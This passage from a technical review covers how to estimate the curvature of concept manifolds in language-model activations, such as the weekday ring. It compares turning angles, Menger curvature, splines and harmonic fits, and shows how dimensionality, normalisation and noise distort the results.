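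Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that the flat stretches in GPT-2 Large become flatter with every layer between the intervention and the measurement. They traced the effect to the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Some pairs of prompts produced no flat stretches at all, so a test based on them can also support continuity.

For the weekday test, Gupta and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted a closed cubic spline through the seven weekday centroids. The main prompts were 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each repeated with all seven days. At layer 2, they subtracted that day's centroid from a chosen point on the spline and added the result to the activation of the day's name. They then read the activation at the end of the sentence, at layer 28 in Llama and Mistral and layer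 42 in GPT-2 XL.

A prompt that asks for a day could make any representation look discrete, because it forces the model to choose among seven names. In Llama, the day names received 74 per cent of the probability after such a question, but only 2 per cent at the end of the neutral sentences.

With equal steps around the ring, the late activation and the output distribution changed slowly near each day and quickly on the arcs between days. This difference grew from layer to layer.

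Gupta and colleagues measured sensitivity at single points by computing the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the late activation with respect to the layer-2 activation. A small displacement v at layer 2 changes the late activation by approximately Jv. The Frobenius norm of J, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is proportional to the root-mean-square response to displacements of equal length in random directions. They evaluated this norm at 56 angles and 17 distances from the ring's centre. In Llama, the norm had seven minima, one at each day, and the regions of low sensitivity extended outwards beyond the ring like spokes.

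The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, for points on the ring.

| Direction of the displacement | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction perpendicular to the space of the centroids | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

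The effect is large only along the ring. The seven minima of the Frobenius norm in Llama are clear on a map, but they amount to a difference of 12 per cent, and GPT-2 XL has a pattern only along the ring. The figure along the ring is the relevant one for measuring curvature, because a curve through the days has to go in that direction.

The names of the days alone could have produced the pattern. Moving around the ring raises and lowers each name's score in turn, and the seven changes add up to a pattern that repeats seven times. Gupta and colleagues removed 14 weekday tokens from the output (each name with and without a leading space) and measured again. The signal became much weaker, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 other tokens also showed the peaks. The tokens with the most regular sevenfold pattern were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar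 to those of the weekday names than a random token's. The names therefore account for a good part of the effect, but not all.

### Time of day, uncertainty and ordinary text

A model might still use the arcs for something, most obviously time of day. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and all seven days. The first principal component of the activations followed the hour, and the next two contained the weekday ring. Almost all the variance (99.8 per cent) among the average activations for each hour lay outside the weekday plane.

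The small remainder shifted in the direction Engels and colleagues had reported, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If each day filled its share of the ring, midnight would lie 22 to 30 degrees from the day's centroid. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts about as large as those caused by the hours.

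They also tested whether the position on the ring affects the hour Llama predicts, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. If the ring represented time continuously, moving halfway to the next day would correspond to twelve hours. Moving the activation the same distance along the difference between "late" and "early" activations, after removing the part of that difference along the ring, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the direction. Llama therefore represents the time of day, but in directions other than those along the ring.

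Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the arcs represent uncertainty between two days. They wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", covering every pair of days and five degrees of preference. As the preference became weaker, the activations moved inwards along the spoke of one of the two days. When both days were equally likely, the activations' average distance from the centre was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than when one day was certain. Once the other day became more likely, 76 to 95 per cent of the activations lay along its spoke. Five other ways of wording the uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern.

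This evidence is weakest for neighbouring days, whose clusters are too close together to separate cleanly. Yet an arc would be most useful for representing doubt between neighbouring days, because an arc between days further apart passes through other days. Tuesday is halfway between Monday and Wednesday on the ring, and it would be a poor way to represent "Monday or Wednesday".

The last test used 49,678 excerpts of ordinary web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. Gupta and colleagues used about a third of them to find the weekday plane and the rest to test it. The activations for one day had a root-mean-square spread of 0.65 ring radii, and neighbouring days were 0.90 apart, so the arcs between days at first appeared filled. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions.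 The spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven separate clusters. Most of the apparent filling had come from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together without rotating the ring.

Every excerpt in the sample ends in the name of a day, so a word such as "weekend" could not appear at the end of one. The arcs contain no named days in context, but they could contain other words that the sample excludes.

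### The case for a continuous ring

The best reply to these results is that the ring behaves smoothly near the output. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this on the arithmetic prompts from the manifold-steering study. Steering the day's name at layer 2 produced stepwise changes, while steering the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth change. Someone who wants to control the output can therefore adjust it continuously by steering along the late ring.

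But smooth output is weak evidence about what the intermediate points mean. Suppose moving an activation from Monday to Tuesday changes the difference between their output scores steadily from +5 to −5. The probabilities then pass smoothly through an even split, whether or not the midpoint represents anything. With only a few layers left, the model can do little computation that would treat the midpoint differently.

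The steps from early steering could also occur if the model stores a continuous value and rounds it to the nearest day in later layers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the causes of flat stretches are poorly understood, and that low sensitivity may not reliably identify activations that occur naturally. They also consider whether the spline produces the flat stretches, because it might leave the model's own path between the centroids. That would weaken the case for seven discrete states, but it would also mean that κ measured along the same spline may not match the curvature of the model's path.

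The choice of concept limits the result more than any of this. There are only seven days of the week, with nothing between Monday and Tuesday, so gaps are more likely for this concept than for almost any other. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

### Better candidates for continuity

Character counts have much smaller gaps. Gurnee and colleagues computed centroids for 150 counts, each one character from the next, and their classifiers for the count had a root-mean-square error of about five characters. Activations for 42 characters must therefore overlap heavily with those for 41 and 43, so a curve through the centroids crosses little empty space. To test whether the model uses the curve, they replaced activations with the averages for whole-number counts, so they didn't test the space between those averages.

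Dates are also promising, since the release dates that Modell studied with the Manifold Probe span 70 years. But the probe makes the fitted curve smooth by design, so its smoothness is not evidence that a curve runs between the points.

A model's beliefs about the mean of a distribution may be the best case, because a researcher can choose any mean and so easily produce inputs that should fall between two known points. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with the same mean and spread. The activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth curve. The researchers could also construct the classifier direction for a mean of 350 by interpolating between the directions for 300 and 400. This is evidence that the value can be read out continuously, though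 not necessarily that the model stores it that way. Moving activations along the curve kept the output close to the intended distribution, while moving them in a straight line made it too broad.

Some evidence for colour comes from models that process images as well as text. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) reports that activations for a sequence of 11 images that changed gradually from yellow to red took intermediate positions. They lay on a straight line when projected onto the plane of the two colour directions, though the path could still bend in dimensions the projection leaves out.

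No one appears to have repeated the weekday study's early-steering test for counts, dates or beliefs about a number. Their curves are plausibly continuous, but this has been tested less thoroughly than the weekday ring's lack of continuity.

### A checklist before reporting κ

Three checks cover most of what can go wrong between the points.

1. Occupancy. Collect inputs whose values should fall between the known ones, and include natural text. Make matched versions that differ only in the concept value, and subtract their average to remove the effect of context. Then compare the remaining spread with the distance between neighbouring centroids. Filled gaps are necessary for continuity but not sufficient, because noise around separate points can fill them too.

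2. Sensitivity. Move along the fitted curve at an early layer, measure the response at a late one, and look for dips at the known values. If there are enough values, refit the curve using only every other one. Dips that appear only at the values used in the fit point to a fault in the interpolation. Dips at the omitted values as well suggest discrete states.

3. Meaning of intermediate points. Leave a value out of the fit, insert the point where the curve predicts it should be, and test whether the model behaves as it does for that value. A blend of the two neighbours is not enough. For example, an equal mixture of normal distributions with means 300 and 400 and standard deviation 100 has the correct mean of 350, but its standard deviation is 112.

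If a concept fails these checks, the turning angles between its points are still meaningful. Let cₖ be the centroid for value k, and let eₖ = cₖ₊₁ − cₖ be the straight step to the next one. The turning angle at cₖ is

θₖ = arccos( eₖ₋₁·eₖ / (|eₖ₋₁| |eₖ|) ).

The turning angle needs no interpolation and doesn't change when all activations grow by the same factor. Seven days at the corners of a regular heptagon give an angle of 51.4 degrees at every day. If the days were instead seven perpendicular vectors of equal length, whose geometry doesn't encode calendar order, every angle would be 120 degrees. Turning angles also depend on how finely the values divide the concept. Twelve months evenly spaced on a perfect circle give only 30 degrees each, so angles can be compared only between layers or models measured at the same values. Dividing the angles by the length of the steps would bring back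 the assumption that the points lie on a curve, which the checks had ruled out.

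## Computing curvature from the recovered points

Dividing a turning angle by a length gives an estimate of κ, provided that a curve runs between the points. The days of the week probably don't meet that condition, but they are still a good test of the formulas. If the seven days form a regular heptagon inscribed in a circle of radius 1, an accurate estimator should give 1 at every corner.

All the estimators need the points in the right order, so it is worth checking that the order of the activations matches the calendar. Seven points allow 360 closed routes, and Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the shortest one through their weekday centroids visits the days in calendar order.

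### Estimates from three neighbouring points

The simplest estimate divides the turning angle θₖ, in radians, by the average length of the two steps that meet at the point:

κₖ ≈ 2θₖ / ( |eₖ₋₁| + |eₖ| ).

On the heptagon, the angle is 51.4 degrees, or 0.898 radians, and each side is 0.868 long, so dividing the angle by the side length gives an estimate of 1.034. This is too high because a straight side is shorter than the arc it replaces. Twelve evenly spaced months would give 1.012.

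Averaging the two steps matters when the points are unevenly spaced. In Llama 3.1 8B, the angles between neighbouring days range from about 44 to 60 degrees. If the narrowest and widest gaps were on either side of the same day, and all the points lay on a circle of radius 1, dividing by the average step would give a curvature of 1.04. Dividing by only the shorter or the longer step would give 1.20 or 0.91.

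Menger curvature avoids the error from replacing arcs with sides. It is the inverse of the radius of the circle through three points. If the triangle they form has area A and sides a, b and c, Menger curvature is 4A/(abc). *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) derives an equivalent form that is easier to compute from activations:

κₖ ≈ 2 sin θₖ / |cₖ₊₁ − cₖ₋₁|.

This works in any number of dimensions, because three points always lie in a plane. On the heptagon it gives 2 × 0.782 / 1.564, which is exactly 1. It also gives exactly 1 for unevenly spaced points on the same circle, and 0 for three points on a straight line. One intermediate line of the published derivation writes the third side of the triangle as the difference of the two steps, when it should be their sum. Code based on that line would return 2.08 for the heptagon, so the heptagon is a useful unit test.

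*The Geometry of Reasoning* applies Menger curvature to the path of a model's hidden states through the steps of a logical argument. It explains that the angle alone isn't enough, because if the third point slides outwards along the same ray, the angle stays the same but the circle through the three points grows. Hosseini and colleagues use a version that first scales every step to length 1. The formula then reduces to 2 sin(θ/2), which depends only on the turning angle θ and not on length. For example, a regular heptagon of any size scores 0.87.

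A Menger curvature close to a circle's is weak evidence that the points form a circle. Menger curvature multiplied by the root-mean-square distance from the centre is 1.13 for seven perpendicular vectors of equal length, compared with 1 for a regular heptagon. The turning angle separates the two cases much better, at 120 degrees for the perpendicular vectors and 51.4 degrees for the heptagon.

Both three-point formulas suit short lists such as days and months, and neither requires a choice of smoothing. They work badly for finely graded values, where the steps between neighboring centroids may be no larger than the errors in the centroids.

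### Derivatives of a fitted curve

With many values, it is better to fit a smooth curve γ(t) to all the centroids and put its derivatives into the formula for κ. A smoothing spline does this with cubic pieces that join smoothly. For n centroids and a label t that runs over a range of length T, the spline minimises

(1/n) Σₖ |cₖ − γ(tₖ)|² + (λ/T) ∫ |γ″(t)|² dt.

The second term is a bending penalty like the one in the Manifold Probe. With λ = 0, the curve passes through every centroid.

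Gupta and colleagues used a closed spline with λ = 0, following *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fitted each coordinate of the full residual stream separately and placed the days at equal intervals of t. On a regular heptagon, this kind of spline has a curvature of 1.08 at the corners and 0.96 halfway between them. The curvature of the fitted weekday ring would therefore show a sevenfold pattern even if the days were evenly spaced around a circle.

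The measured curvature also depends on the labels t assigned to the centroids before the fit, because different labels produce a different spline. Relabelling the curve after the fit leaves κ unchanged. When the centroids are unevenly spaced, a common choice is to make the gaps in t proportional to the straight-line distances between neighbouring centroids.

On a closed curve with densely spaced values and t running from 0 to 2π, smoothing with a positive λ multiplies the amplitude of a harmonic with m cycles by 1/(1 + λm⁴). With λ = 0.01, the first harmonic keeps 99 per cent of its amplitude and the third only 55 per cent. A researcher can choose λ by leaving out some of the centroids and testing how well the spline predicts them. The λ that predicts positions best may be a poor choice for second derivatives, so reporting κ for several values of λ is safer.

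Splines suit open curves with many values, such as release dates or character counts. The usual open smoothing spline has a second derivative of zero at both ends, which makes κ zero there regardless of the data, so the curvature profile should exclude the first and last few values.

For a closed curve, a sum of harmonics is often a better choice:

γ(t) = a₀ + Σₘ ( aₘ cos mt + bₘ sin mt ), for m = 1, …, M.

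The coefficients aₘ and bₘ are vectors in activation space. With n evenly spaced labels and 2M smaller than n, least squares gives aₘ = (2/n) Σₖ cₖ cos mtₖ, and the same expression with a sine gives bₘ. Differentiating the fitted curve is then exact, because each derivative multiplies the m-th harmonic by m and swaps its sine and cosine, apart from signs. On the heptagon, the first harmonic alone gives the whole circle, and κ is 1 everywhere.

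Seven days support at most three harmonics, and twelve months support five. Three harmonics have as many coefficients as there are days, so the curve passes through all seven centroids and leaves no residual for judging the fit. Faster ripples also look the same as slower ones at the sampled points. For example, a cosine with four cycles has the same values at the seven days as one with three, so the fit would treat it as three cycles and underestimate its contribution to κ. Harmonics are unsuitable for the character count because a sum of whole cycles always returns to its starting point.

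### A ripple hidden from above

All these formulas can fail if the points have already lost a dimension. Consider the curve

γ(t) = (cos t, sin t, 0.3 cos 2t).

From above, with the third coordinate hidden, it is a circle of radius 1 with κ = 1 everywhere. In three dimensions, its curvature is

κ = √(1 + 0.36 sin² 2t + 1.44 cos² 2t) / (1 + 0.36 sin² 2t)^(3/2).

The curvature ranges from 0.74, where the third coordinate passes through zero, to 1.56, where that coordinate reaches its highest and lowest points. Yet the third coordinate contributes only 4.3 per cent of the variance.

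The calendar circles bend in a similar way. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* revisits the SAE reconstructions of weekdays and months from layer 8 of Mistral 7B, which Engels and colleagues had plotted in two dimensions. When a third principal component is added, both loops rise and fall along it. Curvature computed from the two-dimensional plot would miss this bending, though we can't tell from the plots alone by how much. Some of the bending may come from kinks in the SAE's reconstructions.

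Every point is also rescaled to length 1 before plotting. This is a reasonable way to remove differences in intensity, but it puts the points on a sphere of radius 1, where any smooth curve has a κ of at least 1. Even a straight line of activations becomes an arc if it misses the origin.

Estimating curvature requires enough points as well as all three dimensions. The table gives the estimates for the heptagon and the rippled curve, each from seven points at equal intervals of t. For the rippled curve, it lists the lowest and highest values at those points.

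| Estimator | Heptagon | Rippled curve, lowest | Rippled curve, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True curvature | 1 | 0.76 | 1.56 |
| Turning angle over average step | 1.03 | 0.94 | 1.26 |
| Menger curvature | 1 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| Closed cubic spline, λ = 0 | 1.08 | 0.87 | 1.89 |
| Three harmonics | 1 | 0.76 | 1.56 |

Menger curvature is exact on the heptagon but misses most of the variation on the rippled curve, because a circle through three widely spaced points averages over the bend between them. The spline overshoots the peak curvature by a fifth. The harmonic fit is exact, but the example favours it, since the curve consists of two harmonics and the fit allows three. With 28 points, Menger curvature gives 1.52 at the sharpest bend and the spline gives 1.58, so the choice of estimator hardly matters. There are only seven days of the week, so any curvature profile for them depends heavily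 on the estimator.

### What κ leaves out

Two curves can have the same κ everywhere but different shapes. For example, a circle of radius 1 and the helix (0.5 cos t, 0.5 sin t, 0.5t) both have κ = 1, but the helix winds upwards and never returns to its starting point.

Torsion, written τ, tells them apart. It is the rate at which the plane of bending turns per unit of arc length. It is 0 for the circle and 1 for the helix. To compute its size in any number of dimensions, let G₂ = |γ′|²|γ″|² − (γ′·γ″)², which is the quantity under the root in the formula for κ. Let G₃ be the determinant of the 3 × 3 table of dot products between γ′, γ″ and γ‴. Then

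|τ| = √G₃ / G₂.

On the rippled curve, the torsion is 0 at the sharpest bends and reaches its maximum, 1.32, where the curvature κ is lowest.

Torsion is harder to estimate than κ because it needs a third derivative, which multiplies the amplitude of the mth harmonic by m³. The third derivative of a cubic spline also jumps from one piece to the next, so a spline would need higher-degree pieces. A curve in six dimensions, such as the one for the character count, has further such quantities, each requiring one more derivative than the last.

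The embedding dimension is usually the better number to report alongside κ, but a threshold on explained variance can leave out a dimension that matters. On the rippled curve, the first two components hold 95.7 per cent of the variance, so a 95 per cent threshold would keep only those two and make the curve look like a flat circle. Listing the variance of each component avoids this problem.

### Surfaces

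On a surface, the curvature of a path has two sources. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *Extrinsic Curvature Estimation by Closest Point Projection of Rays*, set out the standard decomposition:

κ = √(κₙ² + κ_g²).

The normal curvature κₙ comes from the bending of the surface, and every path through a point in the same direction shares it. The geodesic curvature κ_g comes from the path's own turning within the surface. For example, on a sky sphere of radius 1, the points 60 degrees north of the celestial equator form a circle of radius 0.5, so κ is 2. The sphere accounts for a normal curvature of only 1, and the rest is geodesic. Averaging along a path and computing κ therefore doesn't measure the curvature of the surface.

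Two independent circles give a surface whose curvature can be worked out exactly. If a model stored the weekday in one plane and the month in a perpendicular one, the sums of the two vectors would form a torus in four dimensions. *Identifying Neural State Changes due to Gain versus Off-Manifold Displacement* (2026) derives its mean curvature vector, which for circles of radius R₁ and R₂ has length

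½ √(1/R₁² + 1/R₂²).

With both radii equal to 1, this is 0.71, but changing only the day or only the month traces a circle with κ = 1. The torus has no intrinsic curvature.

There are several ways to estimate the curvature of a surface from points. A local quadratic fit takes the nearest neighbours of a point and uses PCA to split space into the two directions along the surface and the remaining normal directions. For each normal direction, least squares then fits the height of the surface as

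z ≈ ½ (a s₁² + 2b s₁s₂ + c s₂²),

where s₁ and s₂ are the coordinates along the surface. The eigenvalues of the 2 × 2 matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b off it are the principal curvatures for that normal direction. In practice, the fit also includes a constant and a slope, because PCA finds the tangent plane only approximately, so each point needs at least six points in its neighbourhood and preferably many more.

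Another approach measures how the tangent plane rotates. Local PCA estimates the tangent plane at each of two neighbouring points. The angle between the planes, divided by the distance between the points, estimates how strongly the surface bends in that direction. For a curve, the plane is the tangent line, and the method reduces to the definition of κ.

Levada computes mean curvature from the covariance of each point's nearest neighbours. The main contribution is speed. On real datasets, the new version runs 50 to 300 times as fast as the original with little loss. The method uses element-wise squares of the eigenvectors, which depend on the coordinate axes even though curvature does not. It would be sensible to check that the estimates stay the same under random rotations of the data before relying on the method for activations.

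Liu and Tsai's own estimator requires no local fit. Inside a circle of radius R, take a point at distance ζ from the edge and move it sideways by a small step h. The nearest point on the circle moves by hR/(R − ζ), which is more than h, and the difference grows as the circle gets tighter. The method applies this idea to a surface in d dimensions:

1. Choose a point x₀ near the surface, find the nearest point y₀ on it, and record the distance ζ between them.
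2. Move x₀ by h in each of d perpendicular directions uᵢ, find the nearest surface point each time, and record its displacement wᵢ from y₀.
3. Put the displacements and the directions into the columns of matrices W and U, and find the eigenvalues μᵢ of WUᵀ that are not close to zero.
4. Compute each principal curvature as (1 − h/μᵢ)/ζ.

The sign depends on whether the surface bends towards x₀ or away from it. The starting point must also be close enough for every nearby point to have a single nearest point on the surface. When a surface has more than one normal direction, each starting point gives only the bending in the direction of its own offset, so the procedure must cover the normal directions one at a time. Measuring the curvature at one point on a two-dimensional surface in the 3,072 dimensions of Llama 3.2 3B would require 12,280 nearest-point searches, or 24 after PCA to eight dimensions.

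The method is very accurate when the nearest points are exact. On surfaces with one normal direction in 8 to 128 dimensions, the largest error in any principal curvature stayed below 0.00021. Liu and Tsai also tested two-dimensional surfaces in up to 100 dimensions, including a torus with radii 1 and 0.5, and the error shrank in proportion to h.

Activations supply only scattered points, for which the results are less encouraging. The nearest sample has to stand in for the nearest surface point, so h must be large compared with the spacing of the samples. On dense samples of a sphere and an ellipsoid in three dimensions, a quadratic fit to the 64 nearest neighbours was more accurate than the rays. For surfaces with several normal directions, the errors on scattered points grew with the number of those directions. Liu and Tsai leave this case to future work, but it is the one that applies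 to feature surfaces in language models. One could fit a smooth surface and then project onto it, but the derivatives of the fitted surface would already give its curvature.

Curvature would be hard to estimate locally on the sky sphere found by Berdnikov and Liokumovich. Their 188 stars, constellations and other objects are about 15 degrees apart on average, roughly the median error in predicting the position of an omitted object, so neighbouring objects are hard to place relative to one another. Constellations also lie further from the centre than stars do, which could produce false bumps in a local fit of the surface.

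The linear map that recovers positions from the activations is evidence for a closed, curved surface, but it doesn't determine the surface's curvature. Such a map can turn an ellipsoid into a sphere, and it can drop dimensions in which the surface ripples.

Bouss, Nestler and colleagues (2025) describe a different method for large datasets in *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows*. They train an invertible network to map recordings onto a flat space, approximate the inverse map by a quadratic function, and compute the curvature from that function. In recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, some of the manifolds were shaped like saddles. The example session had 774 channels, sampled 100 times a second for almost 23 minutes. The method gives Riemannian curvature, which is intrinsic, so it would return zero for the weekday circle and the torus.

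### Why a flat cloud can contain a bent curve

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports a value of 10⁻⁵ for whole clouds of hidden states. This value is the share of variance that local PCA leaves outside its main directions. The study ran six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages and collected about 1,800 hidden states per layer.

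The residual share of variance depends on the size of the neighbourhood as well as on κ, so it is not itself a measurement of κ. For points spread evenly over a short arc that extends a distance s to either side of its midpoint, the share outside the tangent line is about (κs)²/15. On a circle of radius 1, where κ is 1, that share is roughly 10⁻⁵ for s = 0.012 and roughly 10⁻³ for s = 0.12. The residual share also depends on how many directions PCA keeps. Twenty-one points span at most twenty dimensions, so keeping twenty directions would leave no residual, whatever the shape of the cloud.

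The neighbourhoods in this study are also unlikely to be small. The study's estimate of the hidden states' intrinsic dimension peaks at about 20. In a 20-dimensional cloud, halving the distance between neighbours takes about a million times as many points, so 1,800 points are far too few to resolve fine bends.

Even a perfect measurement would describe a cloud that mixes every concept in the text, and 1,800 tokens of Wikipedia may not mention any weekdays. A completely flat cloud would have zero normal curvature, but a path within it could still have any amount of geodesic curvature, like a small circle drawn on a flat sheet of paper.

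The study's second measure, how much the tangent plane rotates between neighbouring points, is closer to a true curvature. The paper reports that this measure stays bounded across all layers and treats that as evidence of a smooth manifold. The evidence is weak because any finite set of distinct points gives bounded values, even if the points come from a surface with sharp creases.

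## How subspace, scale and noise change the result

Researchers can apply the same formula to the same concept and get very different values of κ, depending on how many dimensions they keep, whether they rescale the activations, how noisy their points are and which contexts they average over.

### The number of dimensions kept

For a closed curve built from harmonics, the effect of the subspace has an exact formula. Give the nth harmonic an amplitude aₙ and a plane of its own, spanned by perpendicular unit vectors uₙ and vₙ:

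γ(t) = Σₙ aₙ (cos nt · uₙ + sin nt · vₙ), for n = 1, …, N.

Each derivative multiplies the nth amplitude by n. The planes are perpendicular, so the squared lengths add up to |γ′|² = Σ aₙ²n² and |γ″|² = Σ aₙ²n⁴. Neither sum depends on t, which means that the point moves at constant speed and that γ′ and γ″ are perpendicular. The general formula for κ then reduces to

κ = √(Σ aₙ² n⁴) / Σ aₙ² n².

The root-mean-square distance from the centre is √(Σ aₙ²), and multiplying κ by it gives the normalised curvature.

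Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, predict the amplitudes for calendar words from how often the words occur together. At high n, these amplitudes fall as 1/n. The table uses aₙ = 1/n throughout. Its last column gives the total turning, the number of full turns the tangent makes in one trip around the loop.

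| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Normalised curvature | Total turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| 6 | 83% | 1.46 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.79 | 3.32 |
| 20 | 94% | 2.44 | 6.20 |

For large N, the normalised curvature is about 0.74√N, so it grows without limit. A variance threshold doesn't solve this problem, because the curvature still depends on the threshold. Keeping 95 per cent of the variance takes 24 dimensions and gives a normalised curvature of 2.66, while keeping 99 per cent takes 122 dimensions and gives 5.83.

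The number of values limits this growth. Twelve months span at most eleven dimensions around their centre, enough for five harmonics and one extra pattern that alternates from month to month. The five harmonics give a normalised curvature of 1.79. Karkada and colleagues also trained word embeddings with each of the 365 dates of the year as a single word. If the amplitudes kept falling as 1/n, the 182 harmonics for dates would give a normalised curvature of about 10. Months and dates describe the same yearly cycle, so a curvature for "the calendar" is hard to interpret without the number of values.

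The predictions match the relative sizes of the harmonics better than their absolute scale. Normalised curvature depends only on the relative sizes, so this is another reason to prefer it to κ.

Keeping an odd number of dimensions can separate the sine of a harmonic from its cosine. For example, keeping three dimensions of the curve above leaves (cos t, sin t, ½ cos 2t), whose normalised curvature varies between 0.53 and 2.37. With the fourth dimension included, the normalised curvature is 1.25 everywhere. The sine and cosine of one harmonic have about the same variance, so it is safest to place the cutoff at a clear gap in the list of variances.

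Extra dimensions don't always raise the normalised curvature so much. If all the harmonics have the same amplitude, it levels off at about 1.34, because they lengthen the curve as well as bend it. The total turning still grows in proportion to N. Reporting both numbers lets readers distinguish a curve with a few gentle ripples from one with many fast ones.

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the loss of curvature with a toy circle of 150 unit vectors, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to vectors further away. They call this circle highly curved in 150 dimensions and say its best five-dimensional projection keeps as much of the curvature as possible. If similarity falls off as a narrow bell curve, the harmonic formula gives a normalised curvature of about 1.73 in the full space. It gives about 1.17 for the projection, which keeps a constant offset and two harmonics of nearly equal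 size.

The share of variance that a given number of dimensions captures also depends on the set of vectors. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, six components capture 95 per cent of the variance among the 150 character-count centroids, but only 82 per cent among the weight vectors of the corresponding classifiers.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports that later components of text embeddings often show clear structure, which makes it disputable that the discarded components are just noise. A simple test is to split the inputs in half, compute the centroids for each half and project both sets onto the component. The two sets of coordinates will agree if the component reflects the concept, but not if it is sampling noise. The component should come from a third set of inputs or from only one of the halves, because PCA on all the data picks out directions in which the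 noise happened to be large.

### Scaling activations to unit length

Many analyses divide every vector by its length before computing anything else. For a curve of unit vectors, γ·γ = 1, and differentiating this twice gives

γ·γ″ = −|γ′|².

The acceleration therefore has a component of size |γ′|² that points towards the origin. This component is perpendicular to the direction of travel, so κ is at least 1 everywhere. A straight line that misses the origin becomes an arc of a great circle when its points are scaled to unit length, with κ equal to exactly 1. A measurement of κ = 1 on unit vectors could therefore come from either a circle or a straight line.

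Normalised curvature partly separates the two cases. A full great circle scores 1. A line can cover at most half of a great circle, which scores 0.77, and a 60-degree arc scores only 0.30.

Scaling can also hide bending. If a researcher centres an ellipse, such as a squashed weekday circle, at the origin and then scales every point to length 1, all the points land on a circle.

In their own normalisation step, Llama and Mistral models divide each activation by the root-mean-square of its components before passing it to a layer, then multiply each component by a learned factor. GPT-2 also subtracts the average of the components first. The division gives a vector with d components a length of √d, which is about 55 for the 3,072 components of Llama 3.2 3B. The lower limit on κ is then 0.018, instead of 1 for unit-length vectors. The learned factors change this limit further by stretching some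 axes more than others.

The model normalises the whole activation, including the parts that do not represent the concept. Suppose a concept's values lie on a straight line that extends 1 unit to either side of its midpoint. If the rest of the activation is perpendicular to that line and has length 10, normalisation turns the line into an arc of about 11 degrees, with a normalised curvature of 0.06. But if a researcher first isolates the concept with an SAE, and the isolated line passes 0.5 units from the origin, scaling each point to unit length produces an arc of 127 degrees. Its normalised curvature is 0.59, and nearly all of that bending comes from the analysis.

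Whether to measure before or after the model's normalisation depends on the question. Attention heads and MLP blocks read the normalised vector, so researchers studying what a layer can distinguish should measure the curve after normalisation. The outputs of different layers add up only in the unnormalised residual stream, so researchers studying how the model builds the curve should measure it before normalisation. To obtain the normalised curve, they should apply the model's normalisation to each complete activation and then average. The average of several vectors on a sphere lies inside the sphere, so normalising the centroids instead would give slightly different points.

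### Noise that looks like bending

Consider points on a straight line at equal steps of length h. Each measured centroid has an independent random error with standard deviation τ in each of D directions perpendicular to the line. Without these errors, the second difference cₖ₊₁ − 2cₖ + cₖ₋₁ would be zero. With them, its variance in each direction is τ² + 4τ² + τ² = 6τ², and its typical length is τ√(6D). Dividing by h² gives the apparent curvature:

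κ_noise ≈ τ√(6D) / h².

For τ = 0.05h and D = 6, this is 0.3/h. An error of a twentieth of a step makes a straight line appear to turn by about 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, at every point. The formula holds only while the errors are small compared with the steps, because larger errors also lengthen the steps and the turning angle can't exceed 180 degrees.

Averaging κ along the curve doesn't remove this error, because κ is never negative and so the errors can't cancel. On a curve that bends, the measured κ² is about the true κ² plus κ_noise².

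Finer sampling makes the problem worse. With a step of h = 1 and an error of τ = 0.05, the apparent curvature is 0.3. Halving the step while keeping the error the same raises it to 1.2. If the researcher has a fixed number of inputs and divides them among twice as many values, the error in each centroid also grows by a factor of √2, and the apparent curvature reaches 1.7.

Keeping more dimensions also adds noise. In Llama 3.2 3B, measuring in all 3,071 directions perpendicular to a line, instead of only six, multiplies κ_noise by about 23. A small subspace therefore suppresses both noise and real ripples.

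The usual remedy for noise is smoothing, most simply by comparing each centroid with the ones m places away instead of its immediate neighbours. This divides κ_noise by m² but also weakens real ripples. For a small ripple that takes 20 values to complete a cycle, m = 5 reduces the noise 25-fold and the ripple's measured bending by 19 per cent. With m = 10, the noise falls 100-fold and the measured bending falls by 59 per cent. The best m depends on the length of the ripples' cycle, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

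Liu and Tsai face the same trade-off with scattered points on surfaces. They take steps a few sample spacings long and average over nearby samples. Denser samples improve their estimates only a little, because the step shrinks with the spacing.

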